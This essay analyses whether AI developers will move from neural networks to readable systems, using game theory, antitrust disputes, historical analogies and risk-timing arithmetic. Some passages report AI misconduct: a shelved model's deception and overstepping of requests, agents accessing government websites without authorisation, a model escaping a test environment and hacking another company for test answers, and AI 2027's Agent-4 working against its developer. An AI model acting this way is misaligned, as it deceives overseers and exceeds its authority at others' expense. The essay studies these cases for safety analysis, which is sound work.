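The best evidence that AI can be original comes from problems with exact answers. A Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. For a signal with n measurements, the obvious method takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which engineers have used since the 1960s, takes about n log n.

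In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute a Fourier transform or multiply two whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. Experts widely believed n log n was the best possible for multiplication, according to a note by David Harvey. In November, OpenAI proved that the minimum number of operations for a Fourier transform is about n√(log n) in the standard mathematical model, as Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*.

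For about a million measurements, and ignoring constant factors, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Formula | Approximate number of steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct calculation | n² | 1.1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform | n log n | 21 million |
| OpenAI's November result | n√(log n) | 4.7 million |

The constant factors could cancel the saving in practice. But the results are strong evidence that an AI trained on existing literature can do more than repeat what experts believe. They also show that a lack of early success need not stop an AI. A proof checker accepts only finished proofs, yet AI systems have now completed several very long ones.

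These problems differ from the search for a new AI paradigm in two ways. People had already posed them, so the AI didn't have to decide what was worth investigating. And luck can't get a wrong proof past a proof checker, whereas Epoch's models could get higher scores by chance if they repeated the same experiment. Testing a new way to build AI takes long, noisy experiments, and a poor result may mean only that the idea needs more work.

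People could make the search for alternatives more like mathematics by setting an exact target, such as a program of fewer than a million lines, with no learned weights, that reaches a certain score on a hidden language test. An agent could not meet this target by improving a neural network. The target might be impossible to meet, though, and a score alone wouldn't show that people could understand the program.

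### Would people and AI find a new paradigm sooner together?

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, argue that developers should build AI that works with human researchers at every stage, from choosing problems to analysing results, instead of trying to automate research completely. They point out that past paradigm shifts took people a great deal of work and many dead ends. Because people and AI are good at different things, Weston and Foerster expect a partnership to find the next shift faster and give people more chances to steer it. They also suggest that AI with superhuman skill in machine learning theory might make provably safe AI possible.

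Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, but the 2026 tests fit it fairly well. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could do the engineering and had reasonable first ideas. A person could have told them to run a larger test before giving up, or to start again when the reviews stayed bad. People can also spread the work across different ideas. When Anthropic had nine automated researchers study how to use weak models to supervise stronger ones, each started with a different research direction.

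Even a good partnership could face other constraints. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay that accompanies Kirgis and colleagues' study, mentions limits on computing power and the need to collect data from real-world experiments. A new paradigm would need a lot of computing power while it still performed worse than neural networks.

Weston and Foerster also use "paradigm shift" broadly enough to include improvements to neural networks. One of their examples is AlexNet, the neural network that drew computer vision towards deep learning in 2012. The others are scaling up transformers on web data, training language models on human feedback, and training them on problems with checkable answers. Those three made neural networks more capable. People and AI could find the next shift of that kind much sooner without getting any closer to replacing neural networks.

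## Would developers switch while they are racing?

Suppose someone does build a readable system that can replace a large neural network. A developer would still have to adopt it while its rivals kept improving their networks, and the delay might cost more than the new system was worth. A developer that considers only its own interests will switch if:

P + S > C + L

P is the gain in performance, including lower running costs. S is the part of the safety gain that benefits the developer, such as fewer lawsuits. C is the cost of conversion, and L is what the developer loses to rivals during the delay.

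Suppose, using invented numbers, that P is $2 billion, S is $3 billion and C is $1 billion. Conversion takes 12 months, and each month costs the developer $0.5 billion in lost business, so L is $6 billion. The gains come to $5 billion and the costs to $7 billion, so the developer keeps its neural network. It would switch if conversion took less than eight months.

AI could make conversion cheaper and faster, but it could also make a developer fall further behind with each month of delay, because rivals use AI to improve their networks.

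| Situation | P + S | C | L | Does the developer switch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help from AI | $5 billion | $1 billion | $6 billion | No |
| AI halves the cost and time of conversion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| AI also doubles the cost of each month's delay | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $6 billion | No |

The inequality leaves out the benefit to everyone else. If the switch also spared the public $20 billion of expected harm, it would be well worth making in all three rows, but the developer would not receive that benefit. If the law made the developer pay for 15 percent of the harm, S would rise by $3 billion, and the developer would switch even without help from AI.

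### Two developers waiting for each other

Suppose two identical developers, A and B, face the costs in the first row. If both switch, neither loses business to the other, so each gains $4 billion (5 − 1). A developer that switches alone has a net loss of $2 billion (5 − 1 − 6). Its rival picks up $3 billion of the lost business, and the rest goes elsewhere.

| | B switches | B stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
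| A switches | A gains 4, B gains 4 | A loses 2, B gains 3 |
| A stays | A gains 3, B loses 2 | No change |

Both developers like the joint switch best, but if each expects the other to stay, neither will move first. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If A thinks B will switch with probability p, A should switch when:

4p − 2(1 − p) > 3p

This holds when p is more than two thirds, which is harder to reach with more rivals. If a developer has four rivals, each independently 90 percent likely to switch, the chance that all four switch is about 66 percent. That is slightly too low if a single holdout could do as much damage as B.

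The problem gets worse if the developer that stays gets the whole $6 billion. Staying then pays $2 billion more than switching, whatever the other developer does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to switch is no longer enough, because each developer would earn more by breaking it. A penalty of more than $2 billion for staying would solve the problem in both games.

Developers do seem to watch each other in this way. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety framework that year let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government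 to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. A developer that paused to convert its systems would face the same pressure.

### Why they might all stay

In 2019, Olah called the present paradigm and automated searches for better networks "formidable competitors" to AI that people design deliberately. He thought deliberate design was much less effective and would need a lot of progress to compete seriously. He found this somewhat reassuring, because research on reading networks would then probably help safety before it made AI more powerful. But the same gap in effectiveness gives developers little reason to switch to deliberate design.

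Even safety researchers may prefer to stay with existing methods. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental work. They acknowledge that some other approaches could provide stronger theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether these will be ready in time. Because they think such AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, they want measures that developers can put in place quickly when needed. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit easily into current ways of training and running neural networks, such as better human oversight, monitoring and limits on what a model can access.

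This is a sensible choice for a laboratory that may have only a few years. But if every laboratory makes it, the alternatives will get little investment and will still not be ready when those years are over. Shah and colleagues also worry that competition could cause a race to the bottom on safety, and want developers to agree on standards to prevent it.

Developers also depend on their existing systems, which makes switching harder. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a replacement that was worse at programming would slow down a developer's other work. More than a billion people use AI products, and most of them could accept a replacement easily. Unlike typists who had learned QWERTY, they have little to relearn, because they can talk to any chatbot in ordinary language. But for the same reason, they could easily leave for a rival during the delay.

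Business customers can't switch models as easily, because many have built software around a particular model and tested it thoroughly. If 200,000 of them each had to spend $10,000 on new tests, and the developer had to compensate them, C would rise by $2 billion. This cost grows with every new customer and adds to what the developer has already spent on chips and contracts.

### A reactor chosen in a hurry

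Nuclear power shows how an early choice can outlast the reasons for it. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) describes light water as a technology that came to dominate the market even though people considered it inferior to its rivals. He attributes this largely to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy, which wanted a compact submarine reactor soon. When electricity companies began to order reactors, light water already had a long head start.

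Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to NEI Magazine. The magazine attributes the choice of light-water reactors largely to factors outside the technology. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that path dependence then kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents. In a recent review of the industry, the Cato Institute still describes the two main light-water designs as dominant.

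AI developers are also scaling up a design under pressure for speed, and accidents alone may not make them change it. But it is hard to show that the reactor designs that lost to light water were better. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades and still chose light water for Sizewell B, which opened in 1995. Reactors also take years to build and then run for decades, whereas a company can replace a program overnight. The strongest similarity is probably light water's head start, because engineers, suppliers and regulators all knew it best by the time the alternatives were ready.

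### Reasons to switch without waiting for anyone

In the 2019 discussion of Olah's views, Hubinger pointed out that if the fastest route to powerful AI is also a safer one, developers will take it even if they ignore safety. Developers will likewise switch to a replacement that makes more money than the network, and such replacements are already realistic for narrow jobs.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a neural network that classifies 100 million invoices at 1 cent each. A language model writes a readable program that does the job equally well and costs almost nothing to run. Conversion costs $50,000, including tests, so the program pays for itself in less than three weeks. L is close to zero, because the company can use the network until the program is ready. The game-playing programs in *AutoHarness* also cost much less to run than the language models they beat.

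A readable system may also be easier to get approved. According to Tech Brew, the US government has pressured OpenAI and Meta over pre-release reviews of their models, and Anthropic withdrew two models after an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told the government that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. If such reviews become normal, the systems that pass fastest will have a commercial advantage. Suppose a review takes six months for an unreadable model and one month for a readable one. If each month of delay costs $0.5 billion, the readable system saves $2.5 billion, enough to make the developer in the first example switch.

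Insurance could work the same way. An insurer that can't estimate how often a system will fail has to charge for the uncertainty or refuse to cover the system. A proof that a controller stays within certain limits would make some of those failures much easier to price. But the insurer would still have to account for what the proof leaves out, so a proof about one part of a system might not lower the premium much.

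Attacks by AI give companies another reason to want proofs. OpenAI's models have reached the level of hacking ability the company calls "Critical", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants the world to prepare for other developers to reach that level. A company might once have tolerated an obscure bug because no attacker would spend a month looking for it. That becomes riskier when an AI can search all the company's code with little effort. But this mainly creates demand for verified versions of ordinary software, not for replacements for neural networks.

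Law could do more, because it can change the incentives for every developer at once. It already affects how developers work. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither the law nor the code requires a model to be readable. A regulator could reasonably require readable programs for jobs where they work well, perhaps including some decisions about credit or welfare benefits. Requiring general assistants to be readable would amount to banning them, because no readable one exists yet.

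Regulation can also protect the technology that is already in use. American reactor regulations developed around light-water reactors, which made it harder to license other designs. AI rules that specify how to test a neural network could likewise make it harder to approve a readable system that needs different tests.

### What OpenAI gave up

It is easiest to judge whether a developer will accept delay for the sake of safety when the delay is expensive. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. So OpenAI gave up a model its customers would probably have paid for.

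OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says Jain also described what the company considered high levels of deception, and that the model tended to go beyond the original request without checking back.

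OpenAI had delayed other work too. In August, it paused its largest reinforcement learning run without saying when it would resume. The week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it paused training of its most advanced models because its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

These decisions are good evidence that competition doesn't make every delay impossible. OpenAI acted alone, and no law required it to. But the sacrifice was limited. OpenAI still had a leading model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier in September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In the inequality, L covered a couple of months. Replacing the whole paradigm would probably take much longer. OpenAI also used the time to make a safer neural network, not to look for an alternative to neural networks.

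### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

If each developer is waiting for the others to switch first, they could agree to switch together. But that agreement might include a joint delay, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition.

This question became urgent on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei thought companies would need a government antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one.

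Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies. As Huamani describes, they argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would dictate reduces the value of their subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On their view, the law allows a developer to slow down alone, which loses money in the game, but not to make the agreement that would make slowing down profitable.

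Even announcing a plan to switch could be risky. In the assurance game, each developer needs good reason to believe that the others will switch, and announcing a plan is the obvious way to provide it. Stan reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from this kind of public statement. A court may well reject the complaint, but companies' lawyers will notice it.

The US government has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley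 and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse but proposes a way to structure safety talks.

The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for every form of cooperation. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and describes four routes that offer different amounts of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law already covers such cooperation or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. OpenAI plans to develop shared standards with other laboratories "with or without government support", and wants compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop.

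A shared technical standard, such as a common format for safety proofs, seems much easier to defend than an agreement not to release better models before a set date, but it does less to protect the developer that switches first. A law that applied to everyone would protect that developer without any agreement between companies, though an American law would not bind developers in China.

### Moving 13,000 miles of track in two days

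Railways in the American South once escaped a lock-in by switching together. In the early 1880s, most of them had rails five feet apart, about three inches more than the standard in most of the country. To move freight between the two systems, railways had to change the wagon's wheels or transfer the load to another wagon. A southern railway that converted alone could have connected to the northern network but would have lost its connections with its neighbours, so each had reason to wait for the others.

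The southern US railways agreed on a date, and on May 31 and June 1, 1886, crews moved one rail inwards on about 13,000 miles of track. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Daniel Gross, 2020) argues that a cartel may have made the change possible, because the railways already cooperated to control prices. Freight moved from steamships to the railways, but prices on the affected routes did not fall. Congress passed the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, in 1890.

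This case partly supports both sides of the antitrust dispute. Rivals that could make binding agreements escaped a lock-in that would have been hard for each to leave alone, but customers did not get lower prices.

AI developers would find it much harder to copy the railways. The standard gauge had worked for decades, whereas nobody has built a readable general AI. The main work took two days, so the railways lost very little traffic. Anyone could see whether a company had moved its rails, but a developer could announce a switch and keep training a large neural network in private. So an agreement would need inspections, at least if the developers were in a prisoner's dilemma.

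### Where switching pays

Whether a developer needs an agreement depends mostly on how much it would lose by going first.

| Replacement | Main benefit | Loss to rivals from going first | Would companies adopt it without an agreement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A readable program for a narrow job | Lower running costs | Almost none | Yes |
| A verified version of ordinary software | Fewer successful attacks | Small | Often, if someone can write the specification |
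| A readable system for a regulated job | Faster approval | Small | If regulators reward or require it |
| A general system that outperforms neural networks | Better products | Small, once it is ready | Yes |
| A general system that is safer but weaker | Safety, mostly for other people | Large | Probably not |

Nobody has built either of the general systems. A readable one would probably start weaker than the best networks, though developers could work on it as a side project. They could also follow Tegmark's plan and use their strongest networks only in the laboratory. But customers would then get the weaker system, and a rival could sell them a stronger one.

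Trust was enough for both developers to switch when the replacement performed better than the network, but even a small loss of performance can change that. Suppose the replacement makes each developer $1 billion worse off in performance, instead of $2 billion better off, and everything else in the original game stays the same. If both developers switch, each still gains −1 + 3 − 1 = $1 billion. But if B switches and A stays, A gains $3 billion. A would therefore stay even if it were certain that B would switch, and B would reason the same way. The developers would need an enforceable agreement, or a law with a penalty of more than $5 billion for staying, to make switching the better choice whatever the other one did.

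## Does it matter that lock-in is temporary if the danger comes first?

Even if developers keep an agreement to switch to a safer paradigm, they could switch too late. An AI that could rebuild the field's methods would be an exceptional programmer and researcher, and the same skills would probably help it break into computer networks, design weapons or evade its developers' control. Before developers switched, it might therefore cause the catastrophe that the safer paradigm was meant to prevent.

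*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a cautious AI company, gives this timing objection some support. The plan assumes that scheming becomes a serious worry at about the same time as AI becomes very useful for safety research, roughly when AI speeds up the labour of AI research threefold. A company that slows down later therefore gets more help from its AI, but that AI is also more dangerous.

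### The gap between danger and replacement

Let D be the date when the dangerous period begins, meaning that AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and not yet reliably safe. Let R be the date when people have moved the dangerous work over to a replacement, rather than only demonstrated one in a laboratory.

| Order of events | What lock-in costs |
| --- | --- |
| R, then D | Little, because the replacement is ready before it matters |
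| D, then R | The risk that builds up between the two dates |
| D, then a way to make neural networks safe, then R | The risk until the networks are safe; the replacement adds little |
| D, then a catastrophe nobody can reverse | Everything, because R never comes |

R depends on the date when a network can first build the replacement (B), and on how long people then take to build, check and adopt it (c):

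R − D = (B − D) + c

If the danger and the ability to build arrive together, B − D is zero and the gap is c. The replacement is ready in time only if the builder arrives at least c before the danger. For example, if the switch takes three years, a builder that arrives two years before the danger is one year too late.

### What two years or ten would cost

If the chance of a catastrophe is r in each year, the chance of at least one in n years is:

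1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If lock-in carries a risk of 3 percent a year, an illustrative figure rather than an estimate, the total risk is about 6 percent over two years and about 26 percent over ten. On this calculation, how long the lock-in lasts matters a great deal.

The answer changes if most of the risk falls in the first year. In the last column, the assumed risk is 20 percent in that year and 0.9 percent in each later year, which gives the same total over ten years.

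| Length of lock-in after D | Constant risk of 3% a year | Most risk in the first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3% | 20% |
| 2 years | 6% | 21% |
| 5 years | 14% | 23% |
| 10 years | 26% | 26% |

Shortening lock-in from ten years to two lowers the total risk by about 20 percentage points if the risk is constant, but by between five and six points if the risk is concentrated early, because most of it has then passed before a replacement arrives, even at two years. In that case, people would gain much more by making the first year safer or by having the replacement ready beforehand.

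Risk could also rise as systems get stronger. If the annual risk starts at 1 percent and doubles every year, the total risk is about 3 percent over two years and about 28 percent over five. In that case, a short lock-in would be fairly harmless.

Nobody knows which pattern is right. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project released in 2025, AI rapidly improves AI for only a year or two, as Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* points out. That would put much of the danger early. But a bad first year could lead to more bad years unless something, such as better methods of control, makes the later ones safer.

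Writers on existential risk call a short stretch of high risk before a much safer era a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), suggested that humanity might be approaching a "critical phase". If a long, safe future lies beyond it, even a few percentage points of extra risk mean an extremely large expected loss, and the fact that the lock-in would eventually have ended does little to offset that loss.

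In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought think AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress within a few years, forcing people to make many decisions that are hard to reverse. They argue that people can't always leave these problems to later AI systems. People who hope AI will undo its own lock-in are leaving that problem to later systems, so they need some reason to think the help will come in time.

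### Choosing what comes first

In his paper, Bostrom also proposes what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order.

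Sandbrink and colleagues develop the idea in *Differential technology development* (2022). They recommend advancing defensive technologies, safety technologies and lower-risk substitutes. As a precedent, they cite low-emission energy, a substitute that governments have deliberately promoted. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), argues that the approach is useful only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and finds that both are sometimes possible.

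For AI, verified software would be a defensive technology, tools for reading networks would be a safety technology, and readable programs would be substitutes. Spending money on these now could bring R closer without bringing D closer. A better general coding model, however, helps people attack computer systems as well as build the replacement. Bostrom called developments that help offence and defence equally "neutral". Much of the progress that makes lock-in look temporary may be neutral in this sense.

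### Lock-in ends in both versions of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose best system, Agent-4, appears to be working against the company. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, bring back the weaker Agent-3 and have it design a transparent system, even if that system is less capable. This is still a plan to have a neural network build its own replacement, but the builder is an older and presumably safer network. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee has to decide whether to go ahead with the plan.

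In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. In November 2027, Agent-4 works out how its own circuits operate and rewrites them. It does this by studying tiny networks, extracting better algorithms from them, and scaling up the methods until they work on Agent-4 itself. The result, Agent-5, is "somewhere between a neural net and a traditional computer program", with many of its weights turned into readable but very long and arcane code.

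So the paradigm changes in the bad ending. An AI does much of what supporters of decompilation hope for, but it does so to build a successor that serves its own goals. December is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future. The replacement arrives before the catastrophe and helps cause it, so an early R doesn't help if the wrong party controls the builder.

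In the other ending, the same committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. Researchers shut down Agent-4 and build Safer-1, which has to reason in written English. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead. The company recovers because the US president forces rival American companies to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20 to 50 percent.

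This return to transparency is partial and brief. Safer-1 is still a neural network, and people can read only the reasoning it writes down, not its weights. By February 2028 its successor, Safer-3, has an architecture like Agent-4's. People can no longer follow it, though an earlier model, Safer-2, can. The AI Futures Project describes a chain of such systems, each overseen by the one before. Neither ending leaves people with a powerful system they can read for themselves.

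A scenario is not evidence that events will go this way, and its critics disagree about which half is unrealistic. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that is very pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". The dates have also moved. In November 2025 the project added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level general AI, while its median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2026 the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

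### Could a narrower builder come first?

The model that builds the replacements might not have to be dangerous, though the objection assumes it does. It could be good enough at programming to write them while remaining poor at long-term planning, persuasion or biology. The constructability plan, for example, requires only that the model be very good at programming.

Unfortunately, programming is itself one of the dangerous skills. In 2026 an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment, then hacked Hugging Face, a separate company, to find the answers to its test. An AI that can find and fix obscure faults in a program can probably exploit them too.

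A narrow builder may also be limited in what it can produce. If Tegmark is right that smarter networks can export a larger share of what they know, a builder weak enough to be safe will leave more of the work to neural networks than a smarter one would. This reply is therefore quite strong for individual jobs, where B may already have passed, but weak for the whole paradigm.

### Replacing some things now

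People can reduce the risk before a complete replacement arrives. Suppose that, of the 3 percent annual risk, 1 percent comes from attacks on vulnerable software and 2 percent from everything else. If verified software halves the first part, the total falls to 2.5 percent a year, and the risk over ten years falls from 26 percent to 22 percent. Getting a perfect replacement after eight years instead of ten would reduce the risk by about as much.

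Verified software can also be ready before the dangerous period starts, which makes it more valuable if most of the risk comes early. And it would help contain the builder. The escape from OpenAI's test environment depended on flaws in ordinary software, of a kind that proofs can sometimes rule out. Sandbrink and colleagues add that protective technologies may be useful even after a harmful technology has spread widely.

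The saving could be smaller than this calculation suggests, because an attacker that can't get through the software may trick an employee instead. Companies might also respond to better defences by giving stronger networks more freedom. Still, partial replacement depends less on luck than the other replies do, because it needs neither a perfect builder nor an agreement between rivals.

### A pause to build the alternative

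If c is too long, governments could try to delay D. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends that the United States and China do this through a verified agreement. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers, saying that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

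Under this proposal, called Plan A, developers would pause in the mid-2030s, once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. They would keep these systems in guarded data centres, monitored by AIs from other companies, and use them to study how to make AI safe. Kokotajlo thinks this research might produce designs that are transparent from the start, or systems whose good behaviour people can prove, possibly hybrids rather than ordinary neural networks. In the best case, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, developers would replace machine-learning systems with a more mathematical kind of AI.

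This is the clearest recent proposal for setting aside a period to end lock-in. More time would make transparent AI easier to choose. In Kokotajlo's example, AI that reasons in unreadable internal signals is perhaps five times as efficient as AI that reasons in words. A company with years to spare might accept the less efficient AI, which a company in a race can hardly do.

A pause can't last forever, though. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades before expiring in 2026. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a country using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI easier to train in secret. The replacement for neural networks would therefore have to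 be ready within a decade or two.

A failed pause could even make things worse. If computing power kept growing during the agreement, a renewed race might start with 10 or 100 times as much. Plan A would therefore put new data centres where the rival country could disable or destroy them if the agreement broke down.

Limits on chips might also fail to control the alternative paradigm. In an online discussion of the plan, a commenter told the AI Futures Project that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another participant thought this unlikely, because most improvements in algorithms depend on scale. But a readable general AI that ran on ordinary processors would be such a discovery, and although it would be easier to inspect, it would be much harder to keep from people who would misuse it.

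The researchers put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He also reports that people at MIRI expect officials to approve a system that only seems safe, causing the plan to fail before the useful stage. A pause could provide enough time, but it would be unwise to count on one.

### Would going faster help?

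The opposite reply is that faster progress on neural networks would end lock-in sooner, because an AI able to build alternatives would arrive earlier. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, so this reply is more than hypothetical.

Suppose that without any speedup, the danger starts in four years, AI that can build an alternative to neural networks arrives in six, and the switch takes three more. The gap between the start of the danger and the end of the switch is then five years, and at 3 percent a year the total risk is 14 percent. If everything happens twice as fast, the gap is two and a half years and the risk falls to 7 percent. But faster progress also means more new and poorly understood systems each year. If that doubles the annual risk to 6 percent, the total rises back to 14 percent, and people have two fewer years to prepare before the danger starts.

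AI can write the replacement faster, but people would still have to check it, approve it and agree to use it. If the switch still took three years, the gap would be four years, and at 6 percent a year the total risk would rise to 22 percent.

Faster AI progress does help with dangers that depend on how much time passes and not on AI progress, such as nuclear war or a natural pandemic. Bostrom argued in 2002 for getting superintelligence early on these grounds, since people will have to face its risks at some point anyway and it could then reduce the others. The argument is reasonable if the risk from AI is the same whenever AI arrives, but much weaker if extra time can make AI safer, as the case for replacing neural networks assumes.

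### What would make lock-in permanent?

Human extinction would end the research that Bostrom's completion conjecture depends on, and with it any chance of people switching to a new paradigm. Neural networks might still be replaced, because surviving AI systems could redesign themselves, as Agent-4 does. But people would have permanently lost the chance to get what they wanted from a new paradigm, which is powerful AI that they can check and control. They would also lose that chance if they survived but an AI system held all the power.

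A lasting concentration of human power could have a similar effect. *AI 2027* describes how a few executives or officials might give AI systems secret loyalties and have those systems pass them on to their successors. Rulers with loyal AI soldiers and administrators would no longer need other people's cooperation and would be hard to remove. These rulers would have reason to keep AI unreadable, because a method that reveals a system's hidden goals would also reveal whom it secretly serves.

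People could also make the mistake through a deliberate, well-intentioned decision. Plan A ends with governments giving AI systems final control over things like nuclear weapons, once researchers are very certain that the systems are safe. If the researchers were wrong, governments might be unable to take that control back. Kokotajlo answers that governments can keep extending the pause until the evidence is good enough, but the agreement would have to survive that long.

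Most disasters would not be permanent in this way. A war that destroyed chip factories, or a cyberattack that shut down several developers, could do terrible harm and set research back by years. But the survivors could still choose how to build AI, and they might find it easier to move away from neural networks because they would have fewer working chips and contracts to protect.
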